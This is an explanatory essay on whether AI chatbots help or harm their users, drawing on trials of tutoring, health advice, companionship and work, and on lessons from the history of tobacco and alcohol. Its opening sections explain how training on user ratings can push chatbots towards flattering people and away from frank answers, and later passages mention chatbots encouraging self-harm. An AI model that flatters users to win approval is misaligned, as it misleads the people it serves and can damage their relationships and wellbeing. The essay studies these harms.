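A mistaken thumbs up would matter less if companies only used it to count satisfied customers. But they also use people's judgments to train their models. In a common method, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The company then trains a preference model, a second AI system that predicts these choices by giving each answer a score, *r*:

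Pr(people pick A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that get high scores.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend. A frank answer is worth 6 to them. A flattering answer feels worth 7, but it will later do damage worth 3 to the friendship, so its actual value is 4. People who judge only how the answers feel will pick the flattering one about 73% of the time. The preference model will learn to score it one point higher, and training will push the chatbot towards it. This happens even when the training works as designed, because the people judging the answers didn't count the later damage.

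Companies also typically collect ratings after a single conversation, when the warm models in Kirk's trial had an 11-point lead. Ratings taken a month later would have shown a lead of only 4 points. A company that ignored ratings but tracked how many users returned would still have a reason to make its chatbot more flattering.

There are signs that something like this has happened. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew may be another example. But companies may have made their models friendlier on purpose, so ratings may not have caused the trend.

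A more direct test by Sharma and colleagues gave a weaker result. With Claude's help, they wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, and generated 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model, trained on ratings, to select the best answers. This hardly changed the share of answers that took over the user's judgment. The share should have risen if training on ratings had made the model favour such answers.

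That is mildly reassuring, but the preference model didn't reduce the share of risky answers either. Its makers had also trained it to favour honesty and harmlessness, so a model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might do worse. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader was inconsistent.

Developers can also make chatbots less flattering. According to Stanford, Cheng's team made a chatbot more critical by telling it to begin its answers with "wait a minute". A company that did this might lose customers to a more flattering competitor, although 45% of the people in Ibrahim's choice experiment preferred an AI that didn't flatter them.

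### Ignorance or preference

People who overlook a harm might still accept it if they knew about it. To find out, researchers could randomly assign regular chatbot users to a flattering or a neutral version for a year. They would measure outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as how well users write without AI, or how partners and friends describe their relationship with the user. They would also ask users how the chatbot had affected them and how much money they would want to give it up. If relationships got worse in the flattering group but users in that group said the chatbot had helped, those users would have failed to notice the harm.

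The researchers could then show users the results and ask again how much money they would want. If the amount fell sharply, ignorance had been keeping demand high, and better information would reduce it. If the amount stayed the same but users said they wished they could cut down, present bias would be a better explanation. If they didn't want to cut down either, they might think the comfort was worth the harm.

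A similar experiment could test how the timing of ratings affects training. People would rate their conversations the same day and again three months later, and researchers would train one chatbot on each set of ratings. If the chatbot trained on the later ratings flattered people less, companies could reduce flattery by waiting longer before asking users for ratings.

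## Whether AI products do their users more good than harm

Users often can't tell whether a chatbot is helping them. The best evidence therefore comes from trials that compare people who have one with similar people who don't, and measure exam scores, symptoms or output rather than opinions. The results vary so much by use that it makes little sense to ask whether AI products in general are good for people.

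### Three tutoring trials that disagree

Some of the largest trials are in education. Three of them tested AI tutors and reported results in 2026. One found a substantial gain, one a small gain and one a loss.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a substantial gain from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. Researchers randomly chose half of the classes to spend two of their four weekly lessons working in pairs with Gemini, in a mode designed to guide them with questions. After eight weeks, those classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google equates this with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries, where pupils often learn little in a year. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google was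 testing its own product, though an outside firm wrote and ran the exams.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Struggling pupils in randomly chosen grades did their remedial maths on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while those in other grades had their usual remedial lessons. The Khanmigo group made a small extra gain of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without AI.

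In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an assistant based on GPT-4o to their course websites. Their students' final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower than those in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, the gap was 0.29 standard deviations, which could more easily be due to chance.

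One reason for the disagreement is that students used the tutors more in some places than in others. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around Gemini, and 69% of pupils spent at least 12 hours with it. In Tennessee, the typical pupil messaged Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In Maryland, only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever opened it (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*).

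That last figure makes it hard to believe that using AI directly caused the Maryland result. If the assistant lowered grades only among students who used it, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), which would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Yet about 40% of those users had only one session. Instructors may instead have taught differently once they had the assistant, or those who got it may have happened to be tougher markers. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few tough markers could change the result a lot.

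The tutors also behaved differently. Gemini gave a direct solution in only about 2% of its messages, while the Maryland assistant answered questions directly by default, and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students instead. Not all university trials find harm. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found that students learned more with AI designed by instructors.

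The pupils' starting level may explain some of the gap between the results in Sierra Leone and Tennessee. In Google's trial, the gain shrank by 0.195 for each standard deviation that a pupil started below average. A pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06, close to the figure for Tennessee, where all the pupils were struggling. The match may be a coincidence, but weaker pupils may also gain less because they don't know what to ask.

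AI tutors can teach people who make an effort. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones for people studying for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school, and found equivalent gains. But it excluded sessions in which people put in little effort or kept switching tabs, so the result may not hold in schools, which also have to teach pupils who behave this way.

### Using an ordinary chatbot to study

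Most students use a general chatbot not adapted for teaching. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. That half scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the other half on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later.

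The students who had ChatGPT do the work for them handed in essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. When everyone wrote a second essay without AI a week later, that advantage had disappeared. These students made up only 9% of the AI users, and they chose to work this way, so they may simply have cared less about the topic. But other experiments also suggest that how students use AI affects how much they learn. Contractor and Reyes found six that gave learners the same AI tool and randomly steered some of them towards using it to understand the material. In four of the six, this raised test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

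Students in this trial who used AI thought it had raised their later test score by 3 percentage points, close to the actual gain of about 4. So users don't always misjudge AI's effect on them, though the Turkish students in Bastani's trial failed to notice that they had learned less.

Both groups spent about the same time on the task, whereas a student at home might use AI to finish in ten minutes and then stop. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes cite, those who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. A trial lasting a full school year could show whether students lose more from skipping work than they gain from better explanations. But the control group would probably use ChatGPT anyway, so researchers might do better to give a random selection of students guidance on how to use it, record everyone's study time and set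 exams without AI.

### Health advice

About one American adult in eight uses a chatbot to help decide whether to seek medical care. That estimate comes from a poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026). In the poll, 32% of respondents had used chatbots for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

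Chatbots have enough medical information to help people decide what to do about an illness, but people don't always benefit from it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written accounts of an illness and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three-quarters, chosen at random, used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

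When the researchers gave the same accounts directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 45% of the time. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and were worse at naming a condition.

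The conversations show why accuracy fell so much. The researchers read 30 of them closely, and in 16 the person's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, but usually alongside wrong ones, and people often failed to pick it out. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got a suggestion to lie down in a dark room.

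These participants weren't ill, and models have improved greatly since. A better model might still not help someone who forgets to mention a symptom, unless it asks. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking helps by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of an AI based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among users who later reported a doctor's diagnosis, the four versions that questioned them thoroughly were significantly more likely to include that diagnosis in their five best guesses than the version that let the user lead. The AI also did better than doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors couldn't ask their own questions. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether anyone got better care.

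AI also makes dangerous mistakes when it has all the facts. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 cases written by clinicians. The product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of its responses to emergencies. OpenAI objected that people normally ask follow-up questions and add context (Advisory Board, 2026). That's true, but Bean's trial gives little reason to think that talking with the user would correct the error.

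A chatbot that misses half of emergencies could still help people who would otherwise always have stayed at home, but harm those who would have called an ambulance. To learn which is more common, researchers need to know what people do after the conversation. Yet *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments on self-diagnosis mostly recorded what people intended to do. A better trial would give a random half of a large group a health chatbot for a year, then compare the medical records of both halves for late diagnoses and unnecessary emergency visits. Unnecessary visits also affect other patients, who have to wait longer.

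### Emotional support

The most encouraging trial, reported in 2025, tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College had trained on conversations written by experts. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave a random half access for four weeks while the others waited. Depressed users' symptoms of depression fell by about half, far more than those of people on the waiting list.

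That is a large effect, but a waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who know they are waiting may put off getting help elsewhere. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations, which nobody does for people confiding in a commercial chatbot. The trial shows that a chatbot can relieve depression for at least a month, but not that companions designed to keep people talking do the same.

A 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI is closer to ordinary use. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it made people lonelier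 on average than using no chatbot.

The heaviest users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialised less. Critics quote this result most, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier, even if the conversations helped.

Surveys also make it hard to separate a chatbot's effects from differences among its users. Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, surveyed 1,090 people in China and grouped them by the kinds of support they got from AI. Those who relied on it most for comfort and company had an average well-being score of 1.73, compared with 3.60 for those who got the least support of any kind. Such a large gap probably reflects who turns to AI for comfort, and perhaps differences in how people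 answer questionnaires, more than harm from the chatbot.

Some good evidence shows that therapy chatbots help users, but the evidence for companions is mixed. Companions can ease loneliness for an evening, but Kirk's month-long trial found no lasting emotional benefit from warm models over cold ones. The biggest gap in the evidence concerns heavy users. Researchers could pay a random half of them to limit their use to 15 minutes a day for three months. If their friendships and mood improved compared with the other half, heavy use was harming them. If they became lonelier, that would be evidence against the critics' view.

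### Work

AI can raise workers' output without raising their pay. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an early GPT-based assistant. Their 2025 paper reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and that new and less skilled agents gained the most. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to their pay records. They found that by the end of 2024, chatbots had not changed earnings or hours by more than about 1% in occupations where they should be useful.

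Those Danish figures predate AI agents that can do a day's work on their own, so effects on pay may now be larger in either direction. Workers can also benefit without a pay rise, for example if their work gets easier. The effect on their skills is less certain. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. They also cite one in which programmers who used AI to learn unfamiliar software did substantially worse on a test without it. A firm could settle much of this by giving AI to some teams a year before others, then comparing their pay, promotions and unaided work. Few firms have a reason to test unaided work, because they mostly care about what workers produce with the tool.

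### When the average hides a harmed minority

A trial can find that a chatbot helps people on average even if it badly hurts some of them. Suppose 1,000 people use an AI companion. For 950 of them, well-being rises by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and for the other 50 it falls by 20:

(950 × 2 − 50 × 20) ÷ 1,000 = +0.9

A trial of an AI companion could correctly report a small average benefit even if the companion seriously harmed some users. Researchers couldn't identify those users just by looking for people who got worse, because some people get worse without a chatbot. But they could compare the share who got much worse in each group. If it was 12% with the companion and 7% without it, the companion must have done serious harm to at least some people. Trials of AI tutors and companions usually emphasise averages, which don't show this harm.

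Comparing groups in a trial can't reveal harms too rare to occur in it. By a statistical rule of thumb, if none of *n* people suffers a harm, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial in which none of 1,000 chatbot users suffered a harm would therefore be consistent with a rate of as many as about 3 in 1,000, or 3.6 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

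A harmed minority could also distort estimates of the benefit. Most of the measured consumer surplus from AI comes from heavy users. If many of those users have become dependent on a chatbot, the estimates include large benefits for some of the people it harms most.

### Psychosis and suicide

The most serious alleged harms are also the ones that trials are least able to measure. The best-known figures come from OpenAI, which published estimates in October 2025 based on its own analysis of conversations. In a given week, it said, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

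- 0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent

These are very large numbers, but many people would be in crisis in any group of 800 million. In the US government's 2023 survey of drug use and mental health, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. To compare this with a weekly figure, one has to know how long such a period lasts. If it lasts *w* weeks, the share of adults going through one in any given week is roughly

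1.4% × *w* ÷ 52

With two weeks, the expected rate is about 0.05%, a third of OpenAI's figure. With five and a half weeks, it is 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure misses people who didn't tell ChatGPT about their plans, but it includes people who showed signs of intent without a plan. ChatGPT's users also live all over the world and are younger than the average American adult. The comparison therefore gives no clear sign that suicidal planning is more common among ChatGPT users than among other people.

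Even a clearly higher rate wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused it. People who call a suicide helpline are far more likely than others to be suicidal, because that is why they call. People in despair may likewise turn to a chatbot because it is free, private and available at 3 a.m. OpenAI's figures would look the same whether ChatGPT talked most of these people out of suicide or made things worse.

In a September 2025 interview, Sam Altman estimated that about 1,500 of the people who die by suicide each week had probably been talking to ChatGPT. He reasoned that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week worldwide and that a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT. This calculation assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so it can't show whether ChatGPT changes the risk. Nobody has the evidence to rule out that ChatGPT raises or lowers its users' risk by 5%, which would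 mean causing or preventing about 75 deaths a week.

Chat logs can sometimes show that a chatbot encouraged a particular person to harm themselves, which is reason enough to fix the product, but they can't show how many others it helped. A randomized trial could in principle, but suicide is so rare, at around 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, that the trial would need about 18 million people in each group to detect a 10% increase within a year.

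Researchers would do better to study more common outcomes, such as emergency treatment for self-harm or a first hospital admission for psychosis. AI companies often release a new model to some users before others. If they chose those users at random and linked consenting users' accounts to hospital records, researchers could see whether a more flattering model led to more admissions than a franker one. That would show which version was safer, but not whether people are safer with a chatbot than without one. For that, researchers would need a comparison group without access, which is getting harder to find.

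## Tobacco and alcohol

Researchers have only a few years of evidence about chatbots but more than seventy about cigarettes, which is long enough to compare when scientists found the harm, when the public believed it and when people began buying fewer cigarettes. Alcohol is a second case, and many Americans have only recently begun to worry about light drinking.

### From the first studies to the fall in sales

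In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared the smoking habits of hospital patients in London. *Maintaining momentum*, a history of lung cancer in the United States, counts the study as a landmark. Only two of 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 similar men with other illnesses. Studies like this can mislead if sick people remember their habits differently, so other researchers followed healthy people and recorded who died. In June 1954, the American Cancer Society announced early results for 180,000 older men. Heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar non-smokers, according to the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014).

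In 1954, 83% of Americans told Gallup they had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41% thought it did. Cigarette consumption dipped in 1953 and 1954, then rose to a peak in the early 1960s of about 4,400 cigarettes a year per adult, or twelve a day, counting nonsmokers.

In January 1964, a committee advising the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health spokesman, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Sales fell by 2.2% that year, but by 1965 Americans were buying more cigarettes than in 1963, according to the FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023). Consumption per adult began a long, steady decline in 1973, but the adult population was growing, so total sales rose until 1981, when they peaked at 636.5 billion cigarettes, 31 years after Doll and Hill's study.

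Blizzard (2004), in *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, sets Gallup's figures for belief beside its figures for smoking:

| Year | Said smoking causes lung cancer | Smoked |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 41% | 40–45% |
| 1972 | 70% | 43% |
| 1990 | 94% | 28% (1989) |
| 2004 | About 90% | 25% |

Belief that smoking is harmful rose by 29 percentage points between 1954 and 1972, while smoking hardly changed. After 1990, few people were left to convince, yet smoking kept falling. By 2025, 9% of American adults smoked cigarettes, down from 42% in the mid-1960s, according to the Associated Press' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026). The 9% figure comes from a government survey rather than from Gallup, but the drop is far too large for a change of survey to explain.

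The number of cigarettes sold has fallen much faster than cigarette companies' revenue. The major manufacturers sold 173.5 billion cigarettes in 2022, 73% fewer than in 1981. Altria, which sells Marlboro in the United States, shipped about 45% fewer cigarettes in 2024 than in 2014, but its net revenue was roughly the same, at about $24 billion. Inflation had reduced the value of that revenue, and Altria also sells other products. Still, anyone who judged demand by Altria's revenue would have missed most of the fall in smoking.

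Some people who gave up cigarettes still buy nicotine. According to the American Hospital Association's *Cigarette smoking rate drops to record low 9.9%*, about 7% of adults used e-cigarettes in 2025, and nearly one in five used some tobacco product in 2024.

### Manufactured doubt

Public belief that smoking caused disease lagged behind the evidence partly because cigarette companies worked to delay it. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the chief executives of all but one of the major American companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in mid-December 1953. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to insist that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. The firm ran the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. In January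 1954, the committee published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. *Jan. 4, 1954*, an account in the industry's archives, says the advertisement was meant to reach 43 million Americans.

Most smokers wanted to keep smoking, so the companies only had to make the harm seem uncertain, rather than persuade anyone that cigarettes were safe. Trinity College's *Fake News* quotes a memo from the company Brown & Williamson: "Doubt is our product." The committee's first head, the scientist Clarence Cook Little, argued that statistics alone could not establish a cause and that researchers would first have to explain how smoke produced a tumour.

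Many smokers adopted the same argument. In a 1966 government survey, more than 60% of smokers agreed that the link to cancer was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics". More than half thought that most people wouldn't be convinced until the tobacco industry admitted the harm. In a study published in 1956, better-educated non-smokers were more likely than other non-smokers to accept the evidence, but better-educated smokers were more likely than other smokers to reject it.

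Advertising money may also have kept news of smoking's harms out of magazines. One study found that magazines with an average amount of cigarette advertising were 38% less likely to run stories on smoking and health than magazines with none. In 1983, *Newsweek* published a 16-page health supplement, prepared with the American Medical Association, that failed to name smoking as a major hazard, in an issue with 12 pages of cigarette advertisements. Editors who accepted such advertising may have cared less about health anyway, so the 38% figure probably overstates the effect of the money.

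The Surgeon General's 2014 history concludes that the industry's campaign slowed the decline in smoking. The number of years it added is much harder to estimate, because smokers had their own reasons to disbelieve the evidence, and a few would have found excuses even without the work of Hill & Knowlton, the industry's public relations firm.

### How "light" cigarettes sold reassurance

Smokers who believed the warnings could quit or switch to a cigarette that seemed safer, and the industry made switching easy. Cigarettes that yielded 15 milligrams of tar or less had 2% of the market in 1967, 56% in 1981 and 87% in 2000. From 1967 to 1981, as worried smokers moved to low-tar brands, total cigarette sales rose to their peak.

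The low tar figures came from a machine that took fixed puffs from each cigarette. Manufacturers made tiny holes in the filter, so that the machine drew in air along with the smoke and recorded little tar. People who craved nicotine inhaled more deeply, smoked more cigarettes or covered the holes with their fingers, and took in about as much tar as before. In 2001, the US National Cancer Institute concluded that these changes in cigarettes had not benefited public health.

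Few smokers would have seen even the misleading tar and nicotine ratings on the pack. In 2000, only 3.6% of cigarettes sold came in packs that showed them. Smokers relied on advertisements and on words such as "light" and "mild".

Health officials, like smokers, mistakenly believed that light cigarettes were safer. A 1968 government pamphlet called "If You Must Smoke" gave five suggestions to people who didn't want to quit, and the first was to choose a cigarette with less tar and nicotine. Light cigarettes therefore sold well to people who knew that smoking was dangerous but were wrong about how to reduce the danger. The United States banned the word "light" from cigarette packs in 2010, and companies replaced it with colours such as gold.

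### What made people smoke less

Economists can measure the effect of price better than most other causes, because taxes change at different times in different places. They use the price elasticity of demand:

Elasticity = percentage change in quantity bought ÷ percentage change in price

Frank Chaloupka and Kenneth Warner's research review, *The Economics of Smoking* (2000), found that most estimates of the price elasticity of demand for cigarettes were between −0.3 and −0.5. At −0.4, a 10% price rise cuts sales by 4%. If the companies keep the extra money, their revenue rises by 5.6% (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). This is how Altria could sell so many fewer cigarettes without losing revenue. Smokers respond more over time. The 1994 study by Becker, Grossman and Murphy estimated that a permanent 10% price rise would eventually cut smoking by about 7.5%.

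The companies also behave as though price matters. In 2022, they spent $6.9 billion, 86% of their marketing budget, on discounts that lowered the shop price of cigarettes. That was about 79 cents per pack of 20.

Lawsuits cut smoking mostly by raising its price. In the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, the largest companies promised 46 states $206 billion to settle claims for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies promptly raised their prices by 45 cents a pack. A pack cost a little over $2 at the time, so this was an increase of about 20%:

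−0.4 × 20% = −8%

Manufacturers' sales fell by 10.3% in 1999, while the US Department of Agriculture's estimate of consumption fell by 6.5%. The price rise alone could explain a fall of about that size, which leaves little to attribute to the bad publicity or the agreement's limits on marketing.

Advertising limits have a mixed record. In 1967, the lawyer John Banzhaf persuaded federal regulators to require broadcasters who ran cigarette advertisements to air anti-smoking messages too. The three main television networks ran 1,300 of these messages in 1968. Consumption per adult fell about 5%, from 4,197 cigarettes in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. Broadcasters no longer had to carry the anti-smoking messages, and consumption rose for a while.

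That episode suggests that frequent, vivid warnings reduced smoking more than advertising sustained it, although other things changed in those years too. The industry also moved its money elsewhere, and the five major companies' spending on magazine advertising rose from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976. In a 2000 study of 22 rich countries, Henry Saffer and Chaloupka found that partial advertising bans had little effect, while comprehensive ones cut smoking by about 6%.

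Blizzard gives more credit to restrictions on marketing and public smoking, because the number of smokers began its long decline soon after the broadcast ban. But timing alone can't separate the effect of the ban from that of restrictions on public smoking, since airlines had to introduce non-smoking sections in 1973 and Arizona restricted smoking in public places that same year.

Smoke-free workplaces seem to reduce smoking. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz reviewed 26 studies in 2002 and found that the share of workers who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower in these workplaces, and that those who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day. Some of the difference may come from smokers leaving for jobs where they could smoke.

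Information is the hardest cause to measure because its effect builds up slowly. Warner estimated in 1977 that single events such as the 1964 report cut smoking by only a few per cent, but that consumption per adult in 1975 would have been 20–30% higher without all the anti-smoking publicity. His estimate depends on assuming that smoking would otherwise have kept rising as before, as more women took it up. If he was right, publicity kept smoking well below the level it would otherwise have reached, even in years when sales did not fall.

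### Do smokers know what they are risking?

By the 1980s, the remaining smokers had been hearing the warnings for twenty years. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that they knew the danger and accepted it. He asked more than 3,000 people aged 16 and over how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. In the Cato Institute's *New Cigarette Paternalism*, he reports that by 1997 the average answer was 47, while scientists' estimates ranged from 6 to 13.

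Viscusi also found that people aged 16 to 21 overestimated the risk even more than older people did, and that those who saw more risk smoked less. He concluded that there was little point in campaigns to make young people more aware of the danger. His figures also imply that if smokers exaggerate the risk, accurate information could make them smoke more.

Slovic (1998), in *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?*, replied that a guess about 100 strangers doesn't show what smokers believe about themselves. Unrealistic optimism is strongest for risks people think they can control, such as smoking. People can also know the odds of lung cancer without knowing what it is like to have it.

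In Slovic's survey of 321 high-school students in Oregon, nearly all the young smokers agreed that smoking a pack a day would eventually harm a person's health. But about a third of those who smoked six or more cigarettes a day said there was "really no risk at all" for the first few years, and about 40% said the very next cigarette would probably do no harm. That group included only 50 students. The belief about the next cigarette is defensible, since one cigarette adds very little to a smoker's lifetime risk.

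Slovic's evidence on addiction is stronger. Like Gruber and Kőszegi, he cites high-school seniors who wrongly expected to quit, but he separates heavy smokers from light ones. Of those who smoked at least a pack a day, 32% expected not to be smoking in five years. Five to six years later, only 13% of the pack-a-day smokers had quit, and 72% still smoked a pack or more. Nearly half of those who had smoked one to five cigarettes a day were smoking more. When Slovic asked 58 university students who smoked daily whether they would still start if they could go back, 55% said no and 36% said yes.

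Viscusi and Slovic can both be right, because a teenager may exaggerate the danger of forty years of smoking and still start, expecting to stop after two. A warning about cancer doesn't correct that mistake, and present bias makes it easy to keep putting off quitting.

People tend to overestimate a smoker's chance of lung cancer but underestimate how many times greater it is than a non-smoker's. Viscusi's question could not detect the second error. Jon Krosnick, Neil Malhotra and colleagues later found both by analysing interviews with more than 13,000 American adults and looking at the risk people saw for non-smokers as well as smokers, according to AAU, an association of research universities. Someone who thinks that 47 in 100 smokers and 20 in 100 non-smokers get the disease believes that smoking roughly doubles the risk, but it actually multiplies the risk by more than ten.

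### Alcohol and cancer

The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified alcoholic drinks as a cause of cancer in 1988. In January 2025, Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, recommended a cancer warning on alcohol, as The Spirits Business' *US drinking rate hits all-time low* mentions. His advisory cited a 2019 survey in which only 45% of Americans recognised alcohol as a risk factor for cancer, compared with 89% for tobacco. The advisory seems to have increased awareness. In polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share who said that regular drinking raises the risk of cancer grew from 40% in September 2024 to 56% in February 2025.

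Gallup asks a broader question, about whether one or two drinks a day are bad for health. In 2001, only 27% thought so, while 22% thought moderate drinking was good for people. The figure was still 28% in 2018. It has since risen quickly, while the share of Americans who drink has fallen, as Gallup's *Americans' Drinking Remains at Record Low* (2026) reports:

| Year | Said moderate drinking is bad for health | Drink alcohol |
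|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39% | 62% |
| 2024 | 45% | 58% |
| 2025 | 53% | 54% |
| 2026 | 51% | 54% |

The share of Americans who drink is the lowest since Gallup began asking in 1939, and well below the 68–71% it recorded between 1974 and 1981. By 2026, 86% of Americans had heard at least something about recent studies of drinking and health.

It is unclear whether health warnings caused the fall in drinking, because other things changed at the same time. KSL's *US alcohol consumption at record low as health concerns rise, survey finds* points to the end of a pandemic surge in drinking, and to inflation and interest rates that left people with less to spend. Gallup doubts that marijuana is the cause, because its use has been fairly steady. Drinking has also fallen before without any alarm about cancer. Americans drank about a fifth less alcohol per person in the late 1990s than in 1980. Likely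 reasons include a higher drinking age, campaigns against drunk driving and an ageing population.

The public may have become slightly too worried about moderate drinking. In December 2024, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that moderate drinkers have a higher risk of breast cancer than people who never drink, but a lower overall death rate. Healthy people may be more likely to drink moderately, so the lower death rate doesn't prove that alcohol protects anyone. But the evidence against light drinking has never been as strong as the evidence against smoking.

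Alcohol companies have an interest in how that argument turns out. *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* traces links between the tobacco industry's management of research and the alcohol industry, and notes that researchers have begun to examine industry involvement in studies of light drinking and the heart. In 2018, the US National Institutes of Health ended a $100 million trial of moderate drinking after finding that agency staff had asked alcohol companies for money for the trial.

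### Who buys most of the alcohol

A small minority of people drink most of the alcohol. In *Paying the Tab* (2007), the economist Philip Cook estimated that the heaviest-drinking tenth of American adults averaged 74 drinks a week. The next tenth averaged 15, and the lightest-drinking half had almost none. On those figures, the top tenth drank about three-quarters of all alcohol, and sales would fall by about 60% if they drank only as much as the next tenth.

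Cook's numbers are uncertain because people in surveys report drinking only about half of the alcohol that shops and bars sell. He roughly doubled everyone's answers to make up the difference. If light drinkers forget a larger share of their drinks than heavy drinkers do, he overstated the share of alcohol that heavy drinkers consume.

Aveek Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the 4% of people in England who drank at harmful levels bought 30% of the alcohol and provided 23% of the industry's revenue. Their share of revenue was smaller because heavy drinkers choose cheaper drinks. If everyone had kept within the government's guideline of 14 units a week, about six pints of beer, revenue would have fallen by 38%.

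To see what this does to a seller's incentives, imagine a brewer with 100 customers. Ninety have 3 drinks a week each, and ten have 60:

- 90 × 3 = 270 drinks a week
- 10 × 60 = 600 drinks a week

Suppose a brewer sells 600 drinks to ten heavy drinkers and 270 to ninety light drinkers. It would lose more sales if the heavy drinkers halved their drinking than if all the light drinkers quit. Its managers can sincerely want nobody to become an alcoholic, but the company still loses money whenever a campaign against heavy drinking succeeds. Its sales figures don't show which customers drink socially and which can't stop. Price rises also reduce drinking less among the heaviest drinkers. In a 2009 review of 112 studies, Alexander Wagenaar and colleagues put the price elasticity of heavy drinking at −0.28, which means a 10% price rise would reduce it by about 2.8%.

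### What drinkers get in return

Most people who drink do so moderately, and they get some benefit from it. Michael Sayette and colleagues tested one social benefit in a 2012 experiment that put 720 social drinkers in groups of three strangers. Some groups drank vodka and cranberry juice, and others had drinks without alcohol. Those who drank alcohol smiled together more often, shared the talking more evenly and reported feeling closer to their group.

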